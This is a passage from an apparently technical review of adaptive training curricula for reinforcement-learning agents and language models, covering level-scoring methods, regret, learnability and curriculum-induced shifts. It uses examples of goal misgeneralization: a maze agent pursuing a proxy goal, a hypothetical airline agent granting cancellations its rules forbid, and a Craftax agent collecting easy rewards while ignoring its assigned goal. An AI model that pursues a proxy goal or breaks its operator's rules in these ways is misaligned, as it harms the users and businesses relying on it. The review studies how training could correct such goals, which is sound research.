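$$J_t^{(j)}=\sum_{k=0}^{j-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^j V(s_{t+j}),\qquad \hat G_t^{(n)}=\max_{0\le j\le n}J_t^{(j)}-J_t^{(n)}.$$

$\hat G_t^{(n)}$ is the gap between the best position the agent passed through in $n$ steps and the one it ended up in. MNA averages this gap over different values of $n$ and over the whole episode:

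$$\mathrm{MNA}=\hat C\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\lambda^n\,\hat G_t^{(n)}.$$

The factor $\hat C$ is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Mead and colleagues added it because an impossible level would otherwise get a high score when the critic overestimates the return there.

PVL, MNA and learnability agree up to a constant factor on a level that comes down to one decision, where success gives a reward of 1, failure gives 0, and the critic correctly predicts the success probability $p$. PVL counts only the successes, which beat the prediction by $1-p$ and happen with probability $p$, so it averages $p(1-p)$. MNA counts only the failures, which fall short by $p$ and happen with probability $1-p$, so it is also proportional to $p(1-p)$. MaxMC averages $1-p$, the true regret, once the agent has succeeded at least once. In practice, episodes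 are longer and critics make mistakes, so PVL, MNA and learnability differ.

### What the usual estimates track

Rutherford and colleagues checked what PVL and MaxMC measure in practice using JaxNav, in which a simulated robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal without hitting anything. They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC, collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, and scored every level.

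MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate, so it tended to favour levels that the agent could already solve. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but with so much noise that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the critic, which has to estimate the value of a position from very limited observations. The formula for MaxMC suggests how it could favour solved levels. In a mastered level $R_{\max}$ is high, so a critic that slightly underestimates the value produces a positive score. In a level that the agent has never solved, $R_{\max}$ is low and so is the score.

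They also looked at which levels the methods kept in their buffers, averaged over training.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Chosen for learnability | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The last row is Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the paper's own method. At regular intervals, SFL runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$, and trains on a sample of them. For some tasks, it also mixes in new random levels.

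To compare the resulting agents, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable levels and retested each agent on the small percentage where it did worst. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods did about equally well on average, but SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization on the worst levels. SFL also did better on the worst levels in ordinary mazes.

One other method matched SFL in JaxNav. It scored levels by $1-p$ and sampled only solvable ones, which makes the score close to true regret. The problem with regret-based curricula in these tests was therefore how they estimated regret, not their use of regret itself. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible ones.

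True regret and learnability did about equally well here because the tests measured navigation. For levels in which the agent almost always fails, one rule favors training on them and the other favors leaving them out.

### A confident mistake has low learnability

Suppose the mouse that runs to the top-left corner reaches the cheese by chance in 2% of attempts when the cheese is somewhere else, and that success earns a reward of 1.

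| Level | Success rate $p$ | Regret $1-p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese elsewhere, never found | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, found by accident | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Cheese in the corner, difficult walls | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Cheese in the corner, easy walls | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Regret ranks the distinguishing levels first. Learnability gives the difficult ordinary maze almost 13 times the score of a distinguishing level with $p=0.02$, and it gives that level about the same score as one the mouse has mastered. SFL would therefore tend to skip the levels that could correct the mouse's goal. In the JaxNav runs, it kept 100 of every 5,000 levels, and those had an average learnability of 0.22, so a level scoring 0.02 would have had little chance of being kept.

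An estimate based on the best return seen has a different weakness: it stays at zero until the mouse first finds the displaced cheese, because the best and average returns are both zero until then. After one lucky success, the best return is 1 and the estimate rises to about 0.98. ACCEL lost its advantage in keys and chests because of the same weakness, since agents rarely got a good return by luck there.

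MNA depends on what the critic has learned. In CoinRun, the critic's predictions stayed high near the end wall even after Langosco and colleagues removed the coin. If the mouse's critic likewise values the corner, the average gap in the formula is large when the mouse arrives there and finds nothing. But the factor $\hat C$ sets the score to zero if the mouse has never found the cheese in that maze. If the critic correctly predicts that the mouse will fail, the gap is small, and the score stays low even after a lucky success.

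These conclusions are deduced from the formulas and appear to be untested. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability curricula for goal misgeneralization. They thought such curricula might help to the extent that the curricula promote training on distinguishing levels.

The blind spot might matter less than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the learnability of ordinary mazes falls as the mouse masters them. At $p=0.99$ it is 0.01, so a distinguishing level with $p=0.02$ would eventually move ahead of them. This only works if the mouse still finds the cheese sometimes. More practice at running to the corner could lower $p$ from 2% to 0.1%, and learnability would fall with it. Second, some distinguishing levels are easier than others. If the cheese is a step or two from the corner, the mouse may find it by accident half the time. Such a level has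 the highest possible learnability, and a curriculum could work outwards from there if the level generator produces enough of these intermediate cases.

Learnability does worse when information is hidden. When a mouse has to guess between two identical doors, $p$ stays at 0.5 however long it trains, so the level keeps the maximum score although the mouse has nothing more to learn from it. True regret also stops falling on such levels, as Beukman and colleagues showed, but it would still rank a distinguishing level (regret 0.98) above the doors (0.5).

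Mead and colleagues ran the closest experiment, adding a key and a locked door to ordinary mazes. In most random levels, the agent can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall. In a small subset, the door blocks the only way to the goal, and an agent that has learned to head straight there will fail. These levels resemble distinguishing levels because they are rare and a habit that works almost everywhere else fails in them, but here the agent fails because it lacks a skill, not because it is pursuing a wrong goal.

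In plain mazes, replacing PVL or MaxMC with MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL. The choice of score mattered much more in the mazes with keys, where every test level required unlocking the door. PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, and SFL also did poorly. PLR with MNA was the best of the methods that choose among random levels. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability falls short because it depends only on how an episode ends. An agent that picks up the key but fails to use it has made progress, which can show up in a critic's estimates but not in the success rate.

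The paper's own level generator, which builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, did better still, and its lead grew when the training mazes were larger. It took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL. The results support the view that a score based on success rates can miss rare, important levels, but they don't show what would happen to an agent's goal.

An agent can also have a low success rate because it isn't attempting the task, not because it can't do it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) reports this problem in Craftax, a survival game with many small rewards for things like eating and collecting resources. A language model wrote new levels, each with its own goal, and the curriculum chose among them by learnability. Without a further incentive, the agent collected the easy rewards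 and ignored the level's goal. Its success rate was then low, and the language model could not distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring.

Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus reward for reaching the level's goal, set to at least twice the agent's expected return in the ordinary game. The full method achieved a 17% higher average return than the strongest alternative. The fix was possible because the designers knew which rewards were distracting the agent. If an agent were pursuing a proxy goal that nobody suspected, nobody would know that its low success rate needed a different explanation.

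### When every attempt fails

The same problem arises for language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it does not. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe the widely used method GRPO, which judges each attempt against the others in its group. For $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

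$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so implementations set all the advantages to zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

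For an invented example, take a customer-service agent for an airline. Most customers who ask to cancel a booking are entitled to, and the agent has learned to do whatever the customer asks. When the airline's rules forbid the cancellation, it refuses in only 2% of attempts. The chance that a group of 16 attempts includes at least one refusal is

$$1-0.98^{16}\approx 28\%.$$

In the other 72% of groups, the agent makes the same mistake in all 16 attempts and learns nothing from it. When a group contains one refusal, the formula gives that attempt an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. This correction is strong but rare. If the agent refused only once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% of groups would contain a refusal.

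Many training pipelines filter out groups in which all the attempts get the same reward. *DAPO* (2025) calls this *dynamic sampling*. The system draws more tasks than it needs, drops those where the model is always right or always wrong, and continues until the batch is full. *DAPO* uses this filter mainly because the model got more tasks entirely right as it improved, which shrank the useful part of each batch. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to agents that search for information.

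The groups this filter drops had no learning signal, but dropping them gives their places to other tasks. A task with $p=0.5$ passes the filter almost every time it comes up, while the forbidden cancellation passes about a quarter of the time, so the agent spends more of its training on tasks where its goal makes no difference.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies another side effect of dynamic sampling. On tasks that the model usually fails, the filter increases the average absolute advantage of wrong answers much more than that of right ones. A right answer to such a task is almost certain to be in a mixed group already, while most wrong answers are in all-wrong groups, which the filter removes. With 16 attempts at $p=0.02$, the filter multiplies the average advantage by about 3.8 for wrong answers and by almost exactly 1 for right ones. The model therefore learns mostly to avoid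 the wrong answers it has produced, and less to repeat the rare right one. If the airline agent learns to avoid one way of granting a forbidden cancellation, it might just grant it in another way.

One partial remedy is to reuse past successes. When all the attempts at a task fail, the method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one of them with an earlier correct response to the same task. A single refusal could then be used many times, but the agent must first produce it itself.

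Some pipelines remove hard tasks before training begins. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a language model invents tasks for an agent and keeps only those that it can solve immediately. They call this check "a hidden curriculum selector", because tasks that combine several rules are more likely to fail it. Unlike dynamic sampling, the check removes failed tasks permanently.

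The GRADUS method tries to repair a failed task instead. It replays the proposed solution and the agent's attempt in the environment, then revises whichever was at fault, the task or the attempt. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the results solved 92% of the telecom tasks in a customer-service benchmark, compared with 71% for the strongest alternative using the same task-writing model and the same amount of data. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs, because GRADUS also searched systematically for combinations of rules that earlier tasks had left out.

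### How adaptive curricula for language models score tasks

According to *Manifold Bandits* (2026), many other methods estimate how informative each task is likely to be and sample the informative ones more often. A task usually counts as informative if the model is expected to succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) draws four times as many questions as it needs, makes eight attempts at each, and trains on those with the highest learnability, $p(1-p)$. The paper also proves that, under some assumptions, the squared size of the policy gradient on a question is at most its learnability times another factor. The improvement from one small training step is roughly proportional to this squared size, so a question with very low learnability can't help much in a single step. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this dependence on learnability,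 although the paper notes that others have found better results without the division.

LILO reached the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. The theorem explains why LILO speeds up learning, but it bounds only the improvement from one step on the training questions. The forbidden cancellation is valuable because learning to refuse it could change what the agent does after deployment. But LILO would usually miss it, because at a success rate of $p=0.02$ all eight attempts fail 85% of the time, which makes the estimated learnability zero.

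Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, score whole categories of problems, such as difficulty levels. The score is the average absolute advantage, which for GRPO with success-or-failure rewards equals

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This score also peaks at $p=0.5$, but it falls more gently. At $p=0.02$ it is still 28% of its maximum, compared with 8% for learnability. The curriculum also samples categories in proportion to a function of their scores, so low-scoring categories are still sampled. *DUMP* (2025) uses the same score to choose among datasets.

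The Self-Evolving Curriculum had good but uneven results. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 47.9% to 54.2% on number puzzles harder than those in training, while a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with random order. Scoring by category also has a drawback for correcting goals. If 1% of the cancellation requests are forbidden, the other 99% determine the category's score, and raising or lowering that score doesn't change the proportion of forbidden requests in the category.

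*Ladders of Thought* (2026) scores groups of questions by how much accuracy on held-out questions has improved relative to a baseline. Such a score could reflect the value of training on forbidden cancellations only if the held-out questions included enough of them.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score closer to regret, although it calls the score a learnability reward. One language model both invents coding problems and solves them, with no outside training data. The reward for inventing a problem is zero if all attempts to solve it fail or all succeed. Otherwise it is $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed.

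Zhao and colleagues say that this favours problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the model solves exactly once. Every problem has a correct answer, because a computer has run the code, so the best possible score is 1. The reward is therefore an estimate of true regret everywhere except at $\bar r=0$, where regret is highest but the reward is zero. A task like the forbidden cancellation would receive almost the maximum reward in 28% of groups of 16 attempts and zero in the rest.

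Of these methods, only SPADE can give a positive score to a task that the agent never solves on its own, because it estimates regret from the difference that a hint makes. In one of its generated environments, the agent's average return was 0 without the hint and 1 with it. However, regret is the smaller part of the mixed reward that Liu and colleagues use. It adds at most 0.4, while a task that the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time receives 0.6 before regret is counted.

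They compared this mixture with a score based on how far the agent's success on a task differed from its recent average on similar tasks. The average across eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3 with the mixture and to 55.9 with the alternative. The alternative can give the same score to tasks that the agent always solves and tasks that it never solves. The hint-based estimate also had problems in the two smaller models, where it was negative for long stretches, meaning that the agent did worse with the hint than without it.

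The table compares the scores for a task with $p=0.02$ and one with $p=0.5$, assuming that the estimates of $p$ are accurate.

| Method | What it scores | Score at $p=0.02$ | Score at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LILO | Single questions | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Self-Evolving Curriculum, DUMP | Categories or datasets | 0.28 | 1 |
| Absolute Zero | Problems it invents | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| SPADE | Environments it invents | Depends on the hint | At least 0.6 |

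The experiments behind these methods measured capability. They did not give the model a proxy goal and check whether the curriculum corrected it.

### Regret against a stronger solver

None of these methods for language models measures regret against a separate, stronger solver, as PAIRED tries to do with its antagonist. SPADE comes closest, but it compares the agent with the same model given a hint. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to write the environments, but not to set a standard for solving them.

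Efficiency is part of the reason. *PACE* (2026) presents PLR as a response to the inefficiency of training an explicit antagonist, and running a second large language model on every candidate task would also take a lot of compute.

If every question has a known correct answer, the best possible return is 1, so a designer can compute $1-p$ without a second solver. But the highest-ranked questions would then be those the model can't answer at all, and under GRPO it would learn nothing from them. Rutherford and colleagues saw a similar failure when they scored levels by $1-p$ and impossible levels could be selected.

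A stronger solver would help separate the two kinds of failure. If the solver reliably refuses forbidden cancellations, those tasks are solvable, and the airline agent's low success rate is a reason to train on them. The solver's success still wouldn't show whether the agent lacked an ability or was pursuing the wrong goal. A hint that reminds the agent of the airline's rule could test that more directly. If the hint is enough to make the agent refuse, the agent already had the ability.

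SPADE's hint-based estimate would then be high even if the agent never refused without the hint. But the same model writes the hint, and if it tends to overlook the rule when serving customers, it may also leave the rule out of the hint. The estimated regret would then be close to zero, as in PAIRED when the protagonist and the antagonist both run to the corner.

Once the curriculum finds a level, the agent also needs some way to succeed at it for the first time. An agent that never refuses gets no gradient from a forbidden cancellation, however highly the curriculum ranks that level. A first success could come from more attempts, more varied behaviour, or a demonstration from the stronger solver.

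## What adaptive curricula do to useful cues and to the deployment distribution

An adaptive curriculum changes which levels an agent trains on, and therefore which cues are worth learning. This helps if the agent was memorising its training levels, but hurts if the curriculum breaks a pattern that the agent could have relied on after deployment.

### Recognising a training level

Suppose an agent sees only the squares next to it and has to find a goal. In every training level, a trail of coloured tiles leads to the goal. One level also has a shortcut, and an agent that recognises this level from its first view can take the shortcut without looking for the trail. If a new level begins with the same view but has no shortcut, the agent will still try to take one.

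Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, use this example to explain why memorising levels is harmful. They measure how much the policy $\pi$ depends on the identity of the training level by *mutual information*:

$$I(L;\pi)=H(i)-H(i\mid\pi).$$

Here $L$ is the set of training levels and $i$ is the level the agent is in. $H(i)$ is an observer's initial uncertainty about $i$, and $H(i\mid\pi)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the policy's probabilities for its next move. With 200 equally likely levels, $I$ lies between 0 and $\ln 200\approx 5.3$.

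Mutual information limits the *generalization gap*, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on new levels from the same distribution. If returns span a range of width $D$, then

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(L;\pi)}.$$

Bertrán and colleagues adapted this bound from a supervised-learning result. For 200 levels and returns spanning a range of 1, the gap can be at most 0.23 if the policy reveals the level completely, and at most 0.14 if $I$ is 2.0. A designer can tighten the bound by adding levels or lowering $I$. The bound does not guarantee a good test return, because an agent that ignores everything it sees has zero mutual information and no gap but does equally badly on training and test levels.

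Garcin and colleagues tested whether adaptive sampling lowers $I$ in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and used a linear classifier to predict the current level from the last layer shared by the agent's policy and critic. They compared uniform sampling with two adaptive rules. The original PLR rule favours levels with the highest *value loss*, where the critic's predictions are least accurate. The other rule penalises level identity directly by favouring levels that the classifier identifies less accurately. The scores below are averages over the games, with the test score under uniform sampling set to 100.

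| Rule for choosing levels | Classifier names the level | Estimated $I$ | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49% | 3.31 | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| Highest value loss | 35% | 2.61 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Hardest to identify | 19% | 2.00 | 113 | 97 | 16 |

Value-loss ranking reduced the level-specific information that agents carried, but a linear classifier could still identify the level far more often than the 0.5% expected from guessing. A more flexible classifier might find information that the linear one missed. Directly penalising level identity reduced the gap most but gave the worst test score, because it lowered performance on the training levels. That score was only three points below that of uniform sampling, which is within the variation between runs.

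The effect varied a lot between games. In Bigfish, some levels have a distinctive background that lets an agent work out when and where fish will appear. Value-loss ranking cut the classifier's accuracy there from 67% to 17% and nearly tripled the test score. In Maze, the whole layout is on screen at every step, and none of the rules brought accuracy below 60%. In Dodgeball, value-loss ranking raised accuracy from 45% to 63%, yet the test score improved. Across all games and rules, the correlation between the estimated mutual information and the gap was 0.6.

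An agent can also lose level-specific information and still keep a proxy goal. In CoinRun, value-loss ranking lowered the classifier's accuracy from 22% to 14%, but an agent can run to the right-hand end without recognising any level. The bound can't reveal this problem because it compares training levels with new levels from the same distribution, where the coin is still at the end.

### Why ranking by value loss has this effect

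Suppose two mazes look identical from the starting square, and the agent earns 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. A critic that cannot tell them apart does best by predicting 0.7, so it is off by 0.2 in both. It can reach zero error only by finding some detail that identifies the maze.

More generally, the return that the critic has to predict in level $i$ after a history $h$ of observations is

$$V_i(h)=V(h)+v_i(h),$$

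where $V(h)$ is the average over all levels in which $h$ could occur and $v_i(h)$ is the part peculiar to level $i$. Predicting the second part requires knowing the level. The policy shares most of its network with the critic, so whatever the critic learns about the level's identity is available to the policy too.

A very low value loss may therefore mean that the network has started to recognise the level. Value-loss ranking stops selecting such levels until their loss rises again, so the agent trains less on levels it has begun to memorise.

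Low value loss is an imperfect warning, because a level whose returns happen to match the average also has a low loss, and the ranking drops it for no good reason. Across all runs, the correlation between value loss and mutual information was only −0.18.

Garcin and colleagues also mixed value-loss ranking with uniform sampling. Training scores stayed the same, but estimated mutual information rose from 2.61 to 2.84 and the test score fell from 130 to 125. They take this as a sign that value-loss ranking helps agents generalise by discouraging memorisation, not just by speeding up learning. The five-point drop is about the size of the variation between runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

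Even on a fixed set of levels, this ranking can lower performance. In 3 of the 16 games, it lowered scores on the training levels without improving scores on the test levels. Garcin and colleagues studied one of these games, Miner. Adding more training levels narrowed the gap between training and test scores, but only because the agent got worse at the training levels. The agent still did well when they weighted the levels as the curriculum did. They call the difference between an agent's score on the curriculum's own mixture and its score on the original levels the *shift gap*.

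### Moss, lava and a generator without limits

The shift can be much larger when a curriculum generates new levels. Garcin and colleagues built a grid world in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it and does not know where the goal is. Green moss is more common near the goal, and orange lava is more common far from it. Stepping on lava ends the episode without reward. A good agent therefore explores mossy areas first and avoids areas with a lot of lava.

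The researchers made 512 training levels and 2,048 test levels that followed this pattern. Some agents trained only on the 512 levels. Others trained on levels from a generator that placed moss, walls and lava at random. ACCEL also edited tiles at random. In these levels, moss and lava gave little or no indication of where the goal was. The table shows average returns over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

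| Training method | Source of levels | Original training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | The 512 levels | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| PLR | The 512 levels | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Domain randomization | Random generator | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Robust PLR | Random generator | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| ACCEL | Random generator and edits | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The regret-based agents did poorly even on the original 512 levels. They had learned something, since the ACCEL agents scored 0.66 higher on the levels their own curriculum had selected, but they had learned to search levels where moss was not a useful cue. Their generalization gap was very close to zero, so they would look excellent to anyone who measured only the gap.

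Domain randomization also did badly, and its results varied so much between runs that its lead over ACCEL and robust PLR may be due to chance. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the random generator rather than from selecting levels by regret. An earlier version of the work, *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023), calls this failure "over-generalisation", meaning that the agent learns to solve levels incompatible with the intended task.

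In the initial levels, moss points to the goal and the mouse usually finds its cheese in the same corner. A generator that places objects freely breaks both patterns. Losing the corner pattern is good because the cheese may be elsewhere after deployment, but losing the moss pattern is bad because moss will still point to the goal. Spurious and useful cues can't be told apart from the training levels alone, because the difference depends on the deployment world, about which the generator has no information.

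How much an agent loses by ignoring a cue also depends on what else it can see. A mouse with a clear view of the cheese loses nothing by ignoring the corner, but the agent in the moss world cannot see the goal from a distance, so without the moss it has to search blindly.

A simulation in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) contains a similar problem for ordinary prediction. The predictor can use or drop a feature $X$. Keeping $X$ gives more accurate predictions if noise affects a different variable, but dropping it is better if heavy noise affects $X$ itself. The researchers chose pairs of changes that leave the same trace in the data, so a method based only on that trace can't determine whether to keep $X$.

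### Changing the odds of something hidden

A curriculum can mislead the agent by choosing some levels too often, even if every generated level is realistic. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) use the term *curriculum-induced covariate shift* for a mismatch between how often each environment setting occurs in the curriculum and in deployment. They consider the mismatch a problem when it changes which policy is best.

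In their test case, an agent goes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit earns a reward in each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, with a reward of 3, and the banana is correct in the other 30%, with a reward of 10.

An agent that always picks the apple earns $0.7\times 3=2.1$ on average. One that always picks the banana earns $0.3\times 10=3.0$, which is the best possible average. The minimax-regret policy instead randomizes between the two. If the agent picks the banana with probability $b$, its regret is $3b$ when the apple is correct and $10(1-b)$ when the banana is. The maximum regret is smallest when these two values are equal, at $b=10/13$.

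| Policy | Return if apple is correct | Return if banana is correct | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always apple | 3 | 0 | 2.10 | 10 |
| Always banana | 0 | 10 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Banana with probability 10/13 | 0.69 | 7.69 | 2.79 | 2.31 |

At equilibrium, the adversary raises the share of levels where the apple is correct from 70% to 10/13, or about 77%. Both fruits then have the same expected value, so the agent has no reason to prefer the banana, which is the better choice at 70%.

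The loss at equilibrium is only 0.21, or 7%, and a designer who didn't know how often each fruit was correct might reasonably want the mixed policy. In practice, robust PLR did much worse than it would at equilibrium. Its curriculum kept swinging between mostly apple levels and mostly banana levels, and after 200 million steps the agent had not settled on the banana. Domain randomization used the correct odds, but its average return levelled off at about 1.0 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. The best curriculum chose the number of rooms adaptively and sampled which fruit was correct at the true odds.

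Jiang and colleagues also work out when such a shift is harmless. Let $\tau$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far, $\theta$ a setting of the environment and $\bar P(\theta)$ the probability of that setting in deployment. The expected return of a policy from this point on is proportional to

$$\sum_\theta \bar P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta).$$

If the history $\tau$ is possible under only one setting, only one term is left, and the probability $\bar P(\theta)$ is a constant factor in it. Changing that factor cannot change which policy is best. A curriculum can therefore safely change how often the cheese is out of the corner, as long as the mouse sees the cheese. Changing how often each fruit is correct is not safe, because nothing the agent sees before eating reveals which one is correct.

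The argument requires the curriculum to include every setting that occurs in deployment. If the curriculum leaves some out, the agent may do badly in them even though nothing is hidden.

### Black ice

Ice on a road is a harder case, because the agent discovers it gradually. Jiang and colleagues trained a simulated car on tracks where any tile could have invisible black ice, on which the car could neither brake nor accelerate. The rate of ice varied between tracks and averaged about 6% in the distribution they treated as realistic. A curriculum with a lot of ice could make the car too cautious on dry roads, but one that always used the realistic rate would give it little practice at handling ice.

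Their method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. It uses two copies of the simulator:

1. Robust PLR chooses a track, and the car drives on it in the first simulator.
2. At each step, the algorithm counts the icy and dry tiles the car has crossed and updates the probable rate of ice, starting from the realistic distribution. After 4 icy tiles out of 10, for example, the expected rate is about 19%.
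3. The second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first, then draws new ice for all the tiles ahead according to the updated distribution.
4. The car's next action takes effect in the second simulator. The agent learns from the reward and next state that result there, which Jiang and colleagues call a *fictitious transition*.

The car therefore gets into the situations an icy track produces, but it learns what would usually happen next. If it has already slid several times, it should expect more ice. If it has not, it should expect a mostly dry road, even if the curriculum has put ice around the next bend.

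They compared SAMPLR with domain randomization, robust PLR and *naive grounding*, in which the curriculum chooses the track's shape but always draws ice at realistic rates. The table shows average returns on Formula 1 tracks the agents had not trained on.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (about 6%) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
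| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under realistic conditions and outperformed all the other methods on icier tracks. Robust PLR came last in every row. Its curriculum had included less ice than the others. Jiang and colleagues think this is because a good driver can earn more reward on a dry track, which leaves room for higher regret there. The expected problem, an overcautious driver, therefore did not occur, and the direction of the shift would have been hard to predict.

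At equilibrium, SAMPLR's policy is close to the best achievable in every level that can occur in deployment, including rare ones, given what the agent has been able to observe. This guarantee requires a simulator that can jump to any state and knowledge of how often the hidden settings occur in deployment. The experiment met both conditions, and the researchers knew the distribution of ice exactly because they had chosen it. A real developer would have to estimate it. In his thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) describes making a curriculum's policy fit the randomness of a particular deployment setting as an alignment problem.

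### Levels whose regret cannot fall

SAMPLR also assumes that the curriculum keeps including every kind of level. A regret-maximising adversary may instead keep choosing levels where regret can't fall further, as with the mouse's two identical doors.

Beukman and colleagues built several tasks to test whether this happens. In one, the maze forks and a hidden goal lies to the left or right. The agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct side and -1 for the wrong one. An agent that guesses has a regret of 1 at these forks, while regret in the ordinary mazes is at most 0.9. Robust PLR ended up training the agent almost entirely on forks, and the agent did poorly in ordinary mazes.

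Another task has 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent can see which one in some levels but not in others, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger when it can't. Robust PLR trained the agent almost only on the hidden levels, where no policy can do better than guessing. The agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, repeats the regret game in rounds, first training the agent against a regret-maximising adversary. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels already chosen, removes those levels and starts a new round with the rest. Each round can lower the worst regret among the remaining levels without raising it in the earlier ones. ReMiDi solved every visible-lever level and still did as well as possible on the hidden ones. In a simulated walking task with a four-legged robot, it scored 257,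 while robust PLR scored −50.

These tests probably exaggerate the problem. Beukman and colleagues designed them to contain irreducible regret and gave the adversary exact regret values. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to consistently identify levels with irreducible regret. Stagnation would become more of a problem as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations could arise in which levels, and this is rarely available outside small simulations.

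Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe a possible case outside such purpose-built tasks, in which PLR agents kept returning to complex physics levels they rarely solved. The researchers note the resemblance to stagnation but do not show that regret in those levels was irreducible. The agents also improved when only the network's training changed, so at least part of the problem was in the network, not the levels.

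### The same shift in classifiers

In classification, *covariate shift* means that the mix of inputs changes between training and use while the right answer for each input stays the same. A flexible enough classifier can give the best answer to every input whatever the mix. Jiang and colleagues borrow the term for a slightly different change. In the car example, the same view of the road comes with a different chance of sliding, so the best action for that view changes. The equivalent in a classifier would be a change in the probability of the label given the input.

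An adaptive rule can do this to a classifier as well. Suppose some photographs are so blurred that nobody can tell a cow from a camel, and 70% of them show camels. A classifier that calls them all camels is right 70% of the time. If training gives more weight to misclassified pictures, it will raise the weight of the blurred cows until blurred cows and camels count equally. The classifier then gains nothing in training by favoring "camel", just as the agent gained nothing by favoring the banana. Clear photographs are unaffected because the animal in them can be identified.

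Experiments in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) fit this account. Changing the class proportions in the training data lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding moderate noise to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points, and stronger noise caused severe, erratic failures. The proportions probably mattered so little because most inputs clearly belonged to one class.

Jiang and colleagues note that adaptive curricula have generally had less effect in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning, and they leave the classifier version of the problem to future work. Agents may be more exposed to the problem than classifiers because so much about their environment is hidden when they have to act.

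### Grounding, mixing and revealing

One way to address these problems is to ground the curriculum in what the designer knows about deployment. Naive grounding does this by taking the hidden settings out of the curriculum's control. It works well if a setting matters only at the very end, as with the fruit, but it gives the agent no extra practice with rare conditions such as heavy ice.

Grounding the position of the cheese would undo the benefit of a regret-based curriculum. If the designer restored the original frequencies, the cheese would be in the corner in 99% of levels and the mouse could keep running there. SAMPLR avoids this as long as the mouse can see the cheese, because the history then shows where the cheese is. Redrawing the hidden settings therefore changes nothing, and the mouse learns from the displaced cheese as usual. But the method no longer applies if the designer's model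 of deployment gives displaced cheese a probability of zero.

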